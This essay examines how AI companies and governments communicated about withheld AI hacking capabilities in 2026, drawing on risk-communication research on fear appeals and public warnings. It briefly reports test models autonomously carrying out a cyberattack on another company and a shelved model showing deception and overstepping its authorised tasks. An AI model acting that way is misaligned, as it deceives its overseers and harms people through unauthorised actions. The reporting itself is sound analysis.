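# Explaining withheld AI capabilities to the public: how to warn people so that they act

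## What AI companies have withheld, and what they told the public

A withheld AI capability is something a model can do but its maker keeps from general users, either by not releasing the model or by limiting who may use that function. OpenAI did this as early as 2019, when it held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse. In 2026 the practice became common. On 7 April Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview that it did not plan to offer to the public, because the model could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Google and OpenAI also set limits over the summer, and in December Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to findings about weaknesses in cryptography.

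Few people can check a company's claim that its model is too dangerous to release, because most have no access to the model and could not judge its work if they did. But they can take ordinary precautions, such as installing updates promptly, protecting their accounts with good passwords and a second login step, and calling back on a known number before paying anyone who asks for money. An announcement that a model is being withheld as too dangerous is one of the rare times when millions of people are thinking about computer security. Whether the companies and governments behind the 2026 announcements used that attention to get people to take these precautions depends on what they wrote and for whom.

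### Zero-days, security updates and the patch gap

A retired couple might share one Windows laptop for banking, email and photographs. If Windows has a flaw that Microsoft doesn't know about, called a zero-day, a criminal could find it first. The couple would then have no update to install and could only rely on general caution.

Suppose a researcher finds it first, tells Microsoft privately, and publishes the details only after a fix is available. Security people call this coordinated disclosure. Microsoft writes the fix and releases it as a security update, or patch, on the second Tuesday of the month, its regular day for these. On Wednesday the laptop downloads the update and shows a request to restart. The couple are busy and put off restarting for 12 days.

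Those 12 days are their patch gap, the time between the publication of a fix and its installation on a given device. The gap is risky because any skilled person can compare the software before and after the update, see what Microsoft changed, and work backwards to the flaw. In one respect, then, the couple are worse off than they were on Monday, when almost nobody knew about the flaw that their laptop still has.

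For years people could usually put off a security update for up to two weeks safely, because experts needed a long time to work backwards from a fix to an exploit (a program that uses the flaw to do something the computer's owner never allowed). *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) gives some of the usual reference points. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published the relevant fix. The public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a flaw in widely used office networking products, took about two weeks in 2023. In 2020 the security firm Mandiant studied 25 flaws that attackers had exploited after disclosure, and found that 16 had taken them a month or more.

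### How AI shortens the safe delay

On 8 June 2026, Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic published tests of how much of that margin remains. They used 21 flaws in the core of Windows that Microsoft had fixed in January and February, too late for the flaws to have been in any of the models' training data. They gave each model what an attacker would have on the day of the fix, without source code, and allowed it three attempts at each flaw.

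Mythos Preview produced its first proof of concept in 31 minutes. A proof of concept shows that someone has found a flaw and can trigger it. In this test it crashed the machine, which is far less serious than taking control of it. Within six hours the model had produced proofs of concept for 18 of the 21 flaws. The researchers then asked for complete exploits, which turn an ordinary user's limited access into full control of the computer. Mythos Preview built eight, for $15,700 in computing charges, or about $2,000 each. The longest took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*. None of the models Anthropic was then selling built a complete exploit.

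The 5.7 hours matters more to the couple than the 31 minutes, though the shorter time makes a better headline. A crashed laptop is a nuisance, but an attacker who takes control of one can empty a bank account. In both cases, what used to take weeks now takes hours or less.

A second test used Firefox, a browser that downloads its own updates and needs only a restart to install them. From 18 security patches, Mythos Preview built eight working exploits, the first in just under an hour and all of them in roughly 12 hours. Opus 4.8, a model that Anthropic did sell, built two. Mozilla develops Firefox in the open, and the fixes in the test were in its public source code for a median of 19 days before the release that delivered them to users. Advice to households should reflect this delay, because restarting the browser as soon as an update appears doesn't protect people before the update is released.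 Mozilla has to shorten that wait, and it has since moved its smaller releases from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule.

The Windows flaws are useful only to an intruder who can already run a program on the machine, so none of them alone would let a stranger into the couple's laptop. The Firefox tests ran against only one component of the browser. Xiao and colleagues tested their public models with the safeguards switched off, and they point out that real attackers must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The tests therefore show how quickly one difficult step can go, but they don't establish that anyone was attacking household computers within six hours of an update. Still, the difficulty of that step used to protect people who were slow to update, and Anthropic's researchers found no reason to think it would go on doing so. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws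 as unlikely or less likely to attract an exploit, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14.

Mythos Preview affects the couple even though Anthropic has not released it to the public. Such capabilities spread. Axios reported that by June some open-source models were already finding flaws at a level similar to Mythos, and no company controls who uses open-source models. Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview to the companies that make the world's software so that they could find and repair flaws before criminals did. The model had found thousands of flaws, and *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported on 7 April that over 99% were still unpatched. Each repair reaches the public as an update, which also gives attackers a clue to the flaw. The couple will therefore see more requests to restart and have less time to act on each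 one.

This is a simple message, and it fits on a postcard. It is worth looking for it in the announcements.

### April: Anthropic and Project Glasswing

Anthropic published two documents about Mythos Preview on the same day. The one for general readers was *Project Glasswing* (2026), named after the programme that gave the model to selected defenders. It is clearly written. Anthropic explained in passing what a zero-day is, reminded readers that banks, medical records and power grids all run on flawed software, and warned that the consequences for "economies, public safety, and national security" could be severe if careless or hostile people gained such capabilities. It then described what others would do about the danger. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, would use the model to secure their products, and more than 40 other organisations would also get access. Anthropic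 offered up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations, and promised to help write practical recommendations on matters such as disclosure, update processes and automated patching.

Anthropic addressed industry and governments, and invited other AI companies to join in. It suggested no action for people who used the software, which was nearly everyone.

The second document, the technical post by Carlini and colleagues, did contain the missing instruction. After many pages on flaws in OpenBSD, Linux and other systems, it lists suggestions for defenders. Most are for security staff, such as using AI models already on sale to look for flaws, reviewing disclosure policies and automating the response to incidents. Under the heading "Shorten patch cycles", the researchers wrote that "software users and administrators" would have to install security updates faster, including by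 "enabling auto-update wherever possible". This is sound advice for a household, but the rest of the sentence is about enforcement windows and dependency bumps, which are terms for IT departments. The advice to enable auto-update was the most useful thing Anthropic offered the public on 7 April, but it took up half a sentence near the end of a post that few members of the public would open.

### Governments write to organisations

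Government agencies reacted quickly, and almost all of them wrote to employers. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026), dated 15 April, noted that the newest models could reportedly cut the time needed to find and exploit a flaw from months to hours, and set out how organisations should prepare. Eight days later, New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre responded to Mythos Preview with *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026), which listed questions for senior leaders to put to their security teams. In the same month, UK ministers wrote in an open letter to business leaders about AI threats that most successful attacks exploit outdated software, weak passwords and missing backups. These weaknesses are as common in homes as in offices.

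On 1 May Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned of a coming "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI tools brought decades of hidden flaws to light. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'* reported that he encouraged "all organisations" to prepare. He advised them to start with systems that face the internet, automate updates where they could, and accept that some old technology might be beyond saving. Each point also applies at home, where the old technology could be a phone or router whose maker no longer issues updates. But Whitehouse was writing for people who run networks, and he did not explain what his advice meant for households.

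In the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), issued on 22 June and named after the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, six agency heads wrote that AI would transform both attack and defence, and that "The timeline is not years, it is months." They called for a "whole-of-society response", but under that heading they discussed boards and executives. They addressed their five practical actions (limit exposure, patch faster, deal with unsupported systems, control access, rehearse for incidents) to leaders of organisations, and closed with an appeal to industry.

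Lay people learned of the statement through the press, including Basford Canales's *AI models capable of devastating attacks on governments and business months away* in the Guardian's Australian edition. The agencies had not used the word "devastating". They had also given the newspaper no steps to pass on, so readers got the threat, some background and an expert's view that the next Mythos was "just around the corner". The article also mentioned that earlier in June the US government had barred foreign nationals from using Mythos and Fable 5, a version of the model that Anthropic had made for wider use. Because the government had withheld the models, rather than Anthropic, an Australian reader could reasonably have concluded that the matter concerned only Washington and a company in California.

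### Google and OpenAI

On 21 July, Google announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model for finding and patching software flaws, and made it available only to governments and trusted partners (Tolomia, 2026, *Google is launching three new AI models*). It restricted access as part of a product launch, with much less drama than Anthropic.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI disclosed that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework, the company's scheme for rating dangerous capabilities. A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find zero-days in many well-protected systems and write working exploits for them without human help. OpenAI had concluded this about Astra only the night before, and said it was publishing to be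 "transparent with the public". It listed five steps of its own (stricter security controls, a pause on some internal work, monitoring, tests with government agencies, and advice to its testing partners) but none that the public could take.

Three weeks later, on 27 August, OpenAI published an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. Its language is the most urgent of any company text in the series. It warns that attacks will become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months, and that the hospitals and water plants that communities depend on are at risk. The letter says "Each of us can reduce risk now," but the next sentence defines "each of us" as organisations, cybersecurity companies, technology partners, governments and AI companies. The recommendations are grouped under four headings, and individuals don't appear under any of them.

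On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and announced that the company would release the model but at first limit its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. The wording had improved, and a non-specialist could follow the statement that Astra could "find previously unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them". An OpenAI vice-president, Amelia Glaese, used almost the same words with reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. *Path to Astra* also has a section called "What this will mean for users", which explains that the new safety checks might slow, pause or stop a legitimate task, and that customers might have to review an action before continuing. The section treats people as users of OpenAI's product and doesn't mention that they also own laptops with security flaws.

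Astra came out on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) makes seven points about the launch, including on misuse, whether the model keeps to its limits, and the monitoring of its reasoning. None is advice to the public. Anyone who had worried in August had to work out whether the danger had passed, had been small to begin with, or was now on the market with safeguards. OpenAI's account is closest to the last of these.

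On 28 September OpenAI decided against releasing a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), attributed the decision to alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its makers intend. The model had shown more deception and more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. Households can take no precautions against an unreleased model that misbehaves in a laboratory. It would have been worth a sentence to tell the public so, because people who have just heard about software flaws cannot be expected to know that this alarm is of a different kind.

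On 6 October Anthropic replaced the Glasswing arrangement with three tiers of access, through which security professionals could apply to use models with fewer restrictions on cyber work. This was again news for specialists, and it gave households nothing to act on.

### Did any government advise households?

On 26 April, India's national computer emergency response team, CERT-In, issued a "high-severity" advisory that named Claude Mythos and gave separate guidance for small firms and for individuals. According to Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns* (2026), the agency warned individuals about AI-written phishing messages, faked voices and videos, and impersonation. It advised them to verify suspicious messages, avoid untrusted downloads, choose strong passwords and turn on a second login step.

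This was good advice against fraud. Installing updates is the step that follows most directly from what Mythos could do, but reports of the advisory differ on whether individuals were told to do it. Zee Business and Shubham (2026), in *Government issues advisory against AI-driven cyber attacks for MSMEs, organisations and individuals*, both include automatic updates in the guidance for small firms but not in the guidance for individuals. The Mainstream's *CERT-In warns advanced AI systems are accelerating cyberattack risks* begins its list for users with keeping devices and applications up to date. If that version is more complete, individuals were told to install updates, along with about a dozen other instructions that ranged from Wi-Fi encryption to privacy settings. Someone willing to do only one of these would not have learned which to choose.

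Australia and Singapore also issued guidance, but neither addressed individuals about flaws in their own devices. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026), a series published on 6 July, has separate versions for small businesses, for medium-sized businesses, and for government, critical infrastructure and large enterprises. Households could use the small-business version, though it also covers business websites. Singapore published an advisory for individuals on 28 July. According to Baker McKenzie's (2026) summary, it covered the safe use of chatbots, including protecting personal information, verifying output and keeping healthy boundaries, but not flaws in people's own phones.

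Families had some official guidance. The British agency, for example, has urged the public for years to install updates. But that advice predates Mythos, and nobody in authority told people that Mythos had made updating urgent.

### A newspaper column

Leslie Meredith, who writes a weekly technology column for the Standard-Examiner, a local newspaper in Utah, spelled out what the official texts had left readers to infer. *Change your update habits now that Mythos brings new security risks* (Meredith, 2026) appeared on 21 April, two weeks after Anthropic's announcement and nearly seven weeks before its researchers published their timings. Meredith defined a zero-day in one sentence and explained why Anthropic had withheld the model. She then wrote that the companies with early access would find flaws in their products, so people should expect more updates over the coming year, and a second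 update soon after a first. In her view, it was no longer sensible to wait a while before a big update to let others discover its faults.

The rest is instructions. On an iPhone, the reader should open Settings, tap General and then Software Update, make sure automatic updates are on, and check whether one is waiting. She recommended keeping 15 to 20 gigabytes of storage free, because the update won't install on a full phone, and passed on Microsoft's warning that some Windows updates may not install on a full laptop either. On a Windows laptop, the reader should open Start, then Settings, then Windows Update, and restart promptly when prompted. In Chrome, a notice beside the profile picture offers a relaunch, which takes less than a minute and reopens the tabs.

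Meredith's column does not guide owners of Android phones or Apple computers through the menus, and it offers nothing to people whose devices are too old to receive updates. It does not distinguish the flaws that an update fixes from those that no one has found yet, so a reader might think a fully updated phone is safe. Nobody knows how many of her readers opened their settings that day. Still, in one newspaper page, the column takes readers from an explanation of the withheld model to a button they can press, which Anthropic, OpenAI and the Five Eyes agencies did not attempt.

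### Paralysis and complacency

The couple with the laptop might both have read about the Five Eyes statement. She believes all of it, and thinks that if intelligence agencies expect devastating attacks within months, nothing two pensioners do to a laptop can make a difference. She would rather not look at it. He has read that Apple, Google and Microsoft are working with Anthropic on the problem, and assumes it is being dealt with. When the request to restart appears, either of them would choose to do it later.

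She is paralyzed, meaning she believes in the threat but fear or helplessness keeps her from acting. He is complacent, and doesn't act because the threat seems unreal, remote or already handled by someone else. From outside they look the same. Microsoft could count how many laptops are still waiting for a restart, but it would have to ask the owners to find out which are frightened, which are unconcerned and which never heard the news.

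People who ignore a warning because they feel safe need a different message from people who are too frightened to act on it. A more vivid account of the danger might rouse the confident, but it would probably make the frightened even less able to act. Reassurance might calm the frightened enough to act, but it would confirm the confident in their view that they need not. The announcements of 2026 could have reinforced both reactions, because they used grave language without giving people a step to take and listed powerful partners already at work. People who argue about public warnings tend to assume they know how many people fall into each group, but that has to be settled by evidence.

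There are four competing views of what companies and governments should do. The first is that they should warn the public openly and early, because people are entitled to know of a danger and need time to prepare before others acquire the same capability. The second is that they should issue a warning only if it includes a specific action people can take, because fear is otherwise useless or harmful. The third is that they should focus on protecting people by default, for instance through updates that install themselves, and rely very little on persuasion. The fourth is that the public is right to discount such warnings from AI companies, which gain reputation and influence each time they describe their own products as too powerful to release.

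## The case for warning the public openly and early

People who want AI companies and governments to warn the public openly and early accept that many who hear the warning, such as a retired couple, can't check what a withheld model does or repair a hospital's software. Supporters of early warning think the couple should hear about the danger anyway, much as a town should hear about the chemical plant at its edge.

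### The right to know

US regulators already require chemical plants to warn the public about the dangers they pose. Under the Environmental Protection Agency's Risk Management Plan rule, a company whose emissions could seriously harm a community must work out the worst case and present it to the neighbours at a meeting. Its managers must explain how many people might die, what they are doing to prevent it, and what smaller accidents have already happened.

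Peter Sandman, who has advised companies and governments on risk communication for decades, described the results in *Pre-Crisis Communication* (2013). Companies expected to terrify their neighbours, and many tried to get round the rule by focusing on likelier, milder accidents. Most eventually found that being open worked better. The most common reaction at the meetings was relief. The neighbours had long known that the plant was dangerous, and they were glad to have the subject in the open and to see that managers took it seriously. Sandman is drawing on his consulting experience and gives no figures, but the people he describes learned the worst and were not harmed by it.

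The neighbours have a claim to this information whatever they can do with it, because somebody else created the risk and profits from it while they have to live beside it. The couple with the laptop are in a similar position. They never agreed that anyone should build a model that can break into Windows, and they can't opt out of the consequences, because their bank and their doctor use software too.

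According to Sandman, the public's right to know does not cover details that an organisation must withhold for security. Coordinated disclosure offers a workable way to draw that line for AI. A company can keep an unpatched flaw secret and still tell people that its model finds thousands of such flaws, and how soon it expects others to have the same ability.

OpenAI said it published its August post on Astra partly to be transparent with the public. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it reported that it had paused one stage of training on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. No household could act on this information, but once a company announces a pause, journalists and regulators can ask when it ended.

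Sandman and Lanard (2003), in *Duct Tape Risk Communication*, advised officials to tell people unless there is a strong reason not to. They conceded that vague warnings annoy people who can't use them, but judged that people are far angrier when officials withhold information on the grounds that the public can't use it.

### Silence and rumour

When official sources say nothing, people keep wondering. In *Rumors* (2008), Sandman relies on what the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman called "the basic law of rumor" in 1947, under which the amount of rumour depends on how much a subject matters to people multiplied by how ambiguous the evidence is. Because the two multiply, rumour should die out if either falls to zero. Nobody can make people stop caring whether their savings are safe, so the only way to reduce rumour is to reduce the ambiguity.

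OpenAI's post about its Astra model is a small example of how an early warning can address a false rumor before it spreads. Fortune (2026) reported that in July, AI models OpenAI was testing had planned and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company, without human direction. When OpenAI announced a few weeks later that the unreleased Astra might be dangerously good at hacking, the obvious guess was that Astra had carried out the attack. The post included a short statement that it had not been involved. If OpenAI had said nothing about Astra until its release, the company would have had to fight that guess after it had spread.

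Half-truths can do more damage than silence. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, when many things were going wrong at once, the utility announced that the plant was "cooling according to design". Months later, its public relations director told Sandman that the statement was accurate because engineers design nuclear plants to cool even after serious mistakes. Sandman, who tells the story in *Dilemmas in Emergency Communication Policy* (2003), says the statement damaged the company's credibility beyond repair. An AI company would take the same risk if it assured people that its most dangerous model was safely locked away but didn't mention that freely available models were catching up.

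### How dread turns into laws and budgets

Hospitals and water companies need money to replace old software, and it may take a law to make manufacturers of cheap routers issue updates at all. Politicians are more likely to provide both when voters are worried. Sandman counts public support for spending on preparation among his main reasons for warning people early. Paul Slovic, an American psychologist, spent much of his career studying what makes people worry about one danger more than another.

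In the late 1970s, Slovic and his colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters, students, members of a business people's club and a group of experts to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk and then score each one. *Rating the Risks* reported that the experts' scores closely followed the number of people each one killed in a year, while lay people's scores followed it only loosely. The students and the League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, but the experts judged it much less risky. Almost 40% of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people in a disastrous year, whereas the official Reactor Safety Study had estimated 3,300 prompt deaths from the worst credible accident.

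The lay people judged risk by more than the number of deaths. Slovic's team also asked them to rate the 30 items on nine qualities, such as whether the risk is voluntary, controllable and familiar. Nuclear power scored at or near the extreme on every undesirable quality. The researchers could predict the risk scores of the students and the League members almost perfectly from ratings of dread and deadliness and people's own estimates of deaths.

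The nine qualities reflect two underlying factors, which Slovic later named dread risk and unknown risk in *Perception of risk* (1987). A hazard scores high on dread if people feel they can't control it, it could kill many at once, and the people who bear the risk are not the ones who benefit. It scores high on the unknown factor if it is new, people can't observe it, and its harm is delayed. Dread matters more for politics, because the higher a hazard scores on it, the more people want the government to regulate it strictly.

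Slovic's respondents didn't rate withheld AI capabilities, but the likely ratings aren't hard to work out. The capabilities are new and invisible, households have no control over them, an attack on a power grid could hurt a great many people, and the companies that build the models collect the revenue. Unlike a nuclear plant, whose cooling towers people drive past, a model that its maker never releases gives people nothing to look at. People would probably dread these capabilities if they thought about them, but without an open warning they rarely have a reason to.

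There are signs that public concern about AI can reach legislators. An article that Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026) posted on 10 August 2026 reported that disclosures of security incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had set off a wave of concern, and that US lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. The timing suggests a link, but it doesn't establish that voters' concern influenced the lawmakers.

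Public concern also doesn't always lead to good laws. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain why risks that experts consider minor often cause strong public concern and large costs to society. A legislature responding to dread could spend heavily on stopping rogue superintelligence while leaving water companies with outdated computers.

### Hazard and outrage

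Sandman defines risk as hazard plus outrage. Hazard is how much harm something is likely to do, and outrage is how upset it is likely to make people. He writes in the introduction to his website that knowing one tells you almost nothing about the other.

A communicator's job depends on both the hazard and how upset people are. When the hazard is high and people are indifferent, the job is to rouse them, which he calls precaution advocacy. When the hazard is low and people are very upset, the job is to calm them, which he calls outrage management. When people are upset about something that really is dangerous, the job is to help them cope rather than rouse or calm them, which he calls crisis communication.

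Warnings about withheld cyber capabilities mostly need to rouse people, because the hazard to households is growing and few think about it from week to week. But the warnings also reach people who are already frightened and need help coping. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which posed little immediate danger to households, the task was to calm people.

Sandman is confident that early warning is worth it for everyone. He writes that such warnings almost never cause panic, and that although some people are hard to reach, "there isn't anybody who's harmful to reach." But in the same column he says that scaring people who are already in denial only drives them deeper into it. He could answer that a skilled warning validates their fear and gives them something to do. But then the benefit depends on how well the organisation writes the warning, and the announcements of 2026 gave households almost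 nothing to do.

### The colour-coded terror alerts

Critics of open warnings have a good example in the Homeland Security Advisory System, which the US government introduced in March 2002, six months after the attacks of 11 September. It ranked the terrorist threat from low to severe as green, blue, yellow, orange or red. By early 2006, according to the Transparency Policy Project, the government had raised the national level from yellow to orange and lowered it again seven times. The level never fell below yellow, and it did not change after 2006, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Homeland Security scrapping color-coded alert system* (2011). A traveller who saw the same colour at every airport for years could learn nothing from it.

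People also could not tell what to do when the level went up. In *Reacting to an 'orange alert'*, the radio commentator Bill Seamans recalled that Americans asked Tom Ridge, the head of homeland security, how to respond to orange. Ridge told them to be alert, be aware and carry on as usual. The next day he suggested buying duct tape and plastic sheeting to seal a room against a chemical or biological attack. Comedians mocked the advice. Many thousands of people still queued calmly for supplies, but Sandman and Lanard thought that contempt for the advice had probably reduced the number who followed it.

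The alerts also cost money. The GAO's *Homeland Security* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, recorded that federal agencies, states and local governments questioned both the threat information they received and what they had to spend each time the alert level rose.

*Color Bind* (Shapiro and Cohen, 2007) attributes the failure of the US colour-coded terror alerts to a lack of trust. A president can't make states or private companies pay for extra guards just by raising the alert level. The government had to convince them that the expense was worthwhile, either by sharing the intelligence behind the alert or by earning enough trust that they would act on its word. It did neither. The designers had assumed that people would trust the national leadership, so when many came to suspect political manipulation, the system had no way to regain their trust. AI companies face a similar difficulty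 because they can't publish the exploits that would prove their point, and they are asking for trust from people who may never have heard of them.

In 2009 a task force reviewed the colour-coded threat alert system for the Homeland Security secretary, Janet Napolitano. Its findings, reproduced by Security Debrief, described indifference to the system at best and "a disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst. Half its members would still have kept the colours, which they considered clear and easy to understand. In *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System* (2009), the security writer Bruce Schneier argued that an alert which spreads vague dread and gives people nothing to do is ineffective, and even helps terrorists by keeping people afraid.

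Napolitano announced the end of the colour-coded alerts in January 2011. They had given the public "little practical information", in her words (quoted by OODA Loop). In April her department replaced them with written alerts, which it would issue when it had something specific to say. It had issued none by May 2015, when Grossman (2015) studied both systems in *The Problem of Warning*. After nine years of continuous warnings, the department had apparently found it much harder to issue one with real content.

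### Y2K and the preparedness paradox

The millennium bug, or Y2K, damaged people's faith in warnings. In the 1990s programmers warned that many computers stored only the last two digits of the year and might mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent years and, by common estimates, hundreds of billions of dollars checking and repairing their systems. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong, and many people concluded that the experts had invented the danger.

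The preparedness paradox is that when people prepare well enough to prevent a disaster, its absence looks like evidence that they needn't have bothered. Y2K is only a partial example, because countries such as Italy and Russia did much less than the United States and also had few problems. Programmers certainly repaired real faults, but some of the money spent on preparation was probably wasted, and we can't tell how much from how few problems occurred.

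The same could easily happen with Mythos Preview. If Anthropic's partners repair the flaws it found before criminals exploit them, people will remember April 2026 as a false alarm. The companies can reduce that risk by publishing which flaws they repaired and how serious they were, so that people have some explanation for why nothing dramatic happened.

People who issue a warning can word it to allow for the possibility that nothing happens. Sandman advises communicators to be vivid about how bad things could get while admitting that nothing may happen, as insurance companies do. In his view, a skilful warning that comes to nothing loses its author a little credibility, while a false prediction loses a great deal. OpenAI's statement that it "cannot rule out" a Critical rating was a warning in this sense. The Five Eyes agencies came closer to a prediction when they wrote that the timeline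 was months, not years.

### Bad warnings, or a bad idea?

Supporters of openness reply that the colour-coded alerts were bad warnings, which is no reason to stop warning people. The US government evidently agreed, since it scrapped the colours but kept alerting the public. Even under the old system, it gave a much better warning in August 2004, when it named the Prudential building in Newark and the Washington headquarters of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund as possible targets. People who worked in those buildings knew that the alert was meant for them. Shapiro and Cohen criticised the colour-coded system but still proposed a fairer and more trustworthy one to replace it.

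OpenAI's August post was far more specific than a colour-coded alert, but, as with those alerts, readers could not tell what would bring the level down again. If a warning system only ever raises its level, people will stop paying attention to it, as they did with the colours.

The problem with this reply is that if every warning that fails is by definition a bad one, no failure can count against warning people. The case for openness would need examples of frank warnings that did good even though the public could do little with them. The meetings about chemical plants come closest, but they had advantages that an AI company's blog post lacks, because the neighbours knew where the plant was and could question the people who ran it.

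## The case for tying every warning to an action

Supporters of a stricter rule want companies and governments to hold back a public warning until they can tell people what to do about the danger. They don't deny that people are entitled to know about dangers others create. But they think a frightening message without an instruction can leave people less likely to protect themselves than no message would, because the quickest way to get rid of the fear is to stop thinking about the danger.

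By this rule, Anthropic's April announcement failed because it didn't tell general readers what to do. The company's researchers had already recommended automatic updates near the end of their technical post. Anthropic only had to repeat that advice in the announcement and add where to find the setting.

People who live near a danger seem to want to know what can be done about it. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, European governments tended to reassure the public that their own reactors were safe. When pollsters asked people near the French nuclear power stations at Chinon and Civaux what they wanted to know, on average 11% chose the risk of an accident. Another 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect them if one happened, and 43% asked about accident prevention and the effects of radiation. Kim Witte, a communication researcher, retold the episode in *Generating Effective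 Risk Messages* (1995). She thought the governments had tried to change how large the threat seemed, when people wanted to know what to do about it.

### Dealing with the danger or with the fear

Witte had published the theory behind that argument in 1992, in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*, and named it the Extended Parallel Process Model. It is the most widely used theory of fear appeals today, according to Worthington's *Fear Appeals*. A fear appeal is a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat to the reader. Risk warnings fit that description even when they aren't meant to frighten anyone, since experts define a risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity, and a fear appeal stresses the same two things. A well-made fear appeal also explains the remedy, which Witte noticed that risk warnings often leave out.

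Suppose the wife in the couple with the laptop reads that AI can now break into Windows. She first judges the threat, meaning how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to reach her. If it seems trivial, or somebody else's problem, she thinks no further and the warning has no effect. If it seems serious, she then judges efficacy. She needs to believe that the recommended action works (response efficacy) and that she can carry it out herself (self-efficacy). She could easily hold one belief without the other, for example if she trusts that updates stop these attacks but doesn't know how to install one.

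If she holds both, she deals with the danger and restarts the laptop. If either is missing, she is still frightened but deals with the fear instead, perhaps by avoiding the news, telling herself that the company is exaggerating, or getting angry with whoever alarmed her. Witte calls this fear control, as opposed to danger control, and argues that each interferes with the other, so someone who is trying not to think about hackers doesn't install updates. In Witte's account, the size of the threat determines how strongly people react, and their sense of efficacy determines whether they try to control the danger or the fear.

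When a warning leaves out the remedy, Witte expects readers to judge from past experience and existing beliefs whether they can do anything effective about the threat. Someone whose printer stopped working after the last update will draw on that experience.

Witte also described a critical point, at which the threat begins to outweigh a person's confidence in the remedy. People who are sure of the remedy never reach it, so a more alarming message only makes them more eager to act. People who see no remedy reach it as soon as they notice the threat. People with moderate confidence act while the threat seems manageable and give up once it seems too big. A more alarming message can make this last group give up if the advice doesn't also improve. The companies took this risk in 2026, when their language grew graver between April and August but they still gave households no advice.

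### Where a "too dangerous to release" headline lands

Witte's two judgements give four kinds of reader.

| | Believes an action would work and can do it | Knows of no action, or can't do it |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat seems serious and close** | Deals with the danger: installs the update, turns on automatic updating | Deals with the fear: avoids the subject, calls it hype, gets angry |
| **Threat seems minor or remote** | Does nothing, although the remedy is easy | Does nothing |

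Readers who believe a "too dangerous to release" headline will mostly fall in the top right-hand cell, because the headline describes a grave threat and offers no remedy. The wife is already there. Witte reached a similar conclusion about other technologies by comparing her scheme with Slovic's ratings of dread and unfamiliarity. She suggested that the hazards people find both dreadful and unknown, such as reactor accidents and DNA technology, are also the ones they feel least able to do anything about, though she admitted the two schemes do not match perfectly.

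The husband is in the bottom row because he thinks the companies have the matter under control. An instruction alone won't get him to act. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency and the Surgeon General's office advised some 80 million households to test their homes for radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground and causes lung cancer. The tests were simple and cheap, but most people ignored the advice. Witte, drawing on an account by Sandman, attributed this to a lack of alarm. Householders who suspected that their own house had a bad radon problem were more willing to check. A warning tied to an action therefore still has to include the threat. To reach both husband and wife, a writer has to make the danger real to him without adding to her alarm, and put the action close enough to the threat that she reads it before she turns the page.

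Witte proposed finding out which reaction dominates in an audience by having people rate the threat and their efficacy, then subtracting the threat score from the efficacy score. In her example, a person with a threat score of 22 and an efficacy score of 7 gets −15, so a communicator should expect fear control and write only about the remedy. Another person with the same threat score and an efficacy score of 23 gets +1 and is ready to act.

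Witte's own tests of the formula were weak. She gave AIDS-prevention messages to 40 students in one study and 146 in another, then compared students with positive scores to those with negative scores. The positive group had better attitudes to condoms in both studies, but the groups did not differ reliably in what they intended to do or in what they reported doing six weeks later. Witte described the results as preliminary. The formula as she tested it was also flawed, because she measured each score against the group's average, so about half of any audience would come out as frightened even if everyone in it were calm. The idea that efficacy shapes the reaction has better support elsewhere. In *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), Witte and Mike Allen pooled many experiments and found the most defensive reactions where fear was strong and efficacy was weak.

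### The price of acting

Witte built partly on protection motivation theory, which the psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed in 1975 and revised in 1983. In Rogers's theory, people also weigh up a threat and a remedy, but they consider two other things that are easy to forget when writing a warning. The first is the reward for doing nothing. Someone who postpones a restart keeps her half-written email on the screen and gets on with her evening. The second is the time, money or trouble the precaution takes, which people subtract from its benefits. A person can believe in the threat, trust the update and know how to install it, and still decide not to bother tonight. Most reasons people give for delaying updates are of this kind. The theory suggests that a warning should say what the precaution involves and ask for as little as possible. Meredith did this in her newspaper column when she told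 readers how little trouble a Chrome relaunch would be.

### Finding out what people already think

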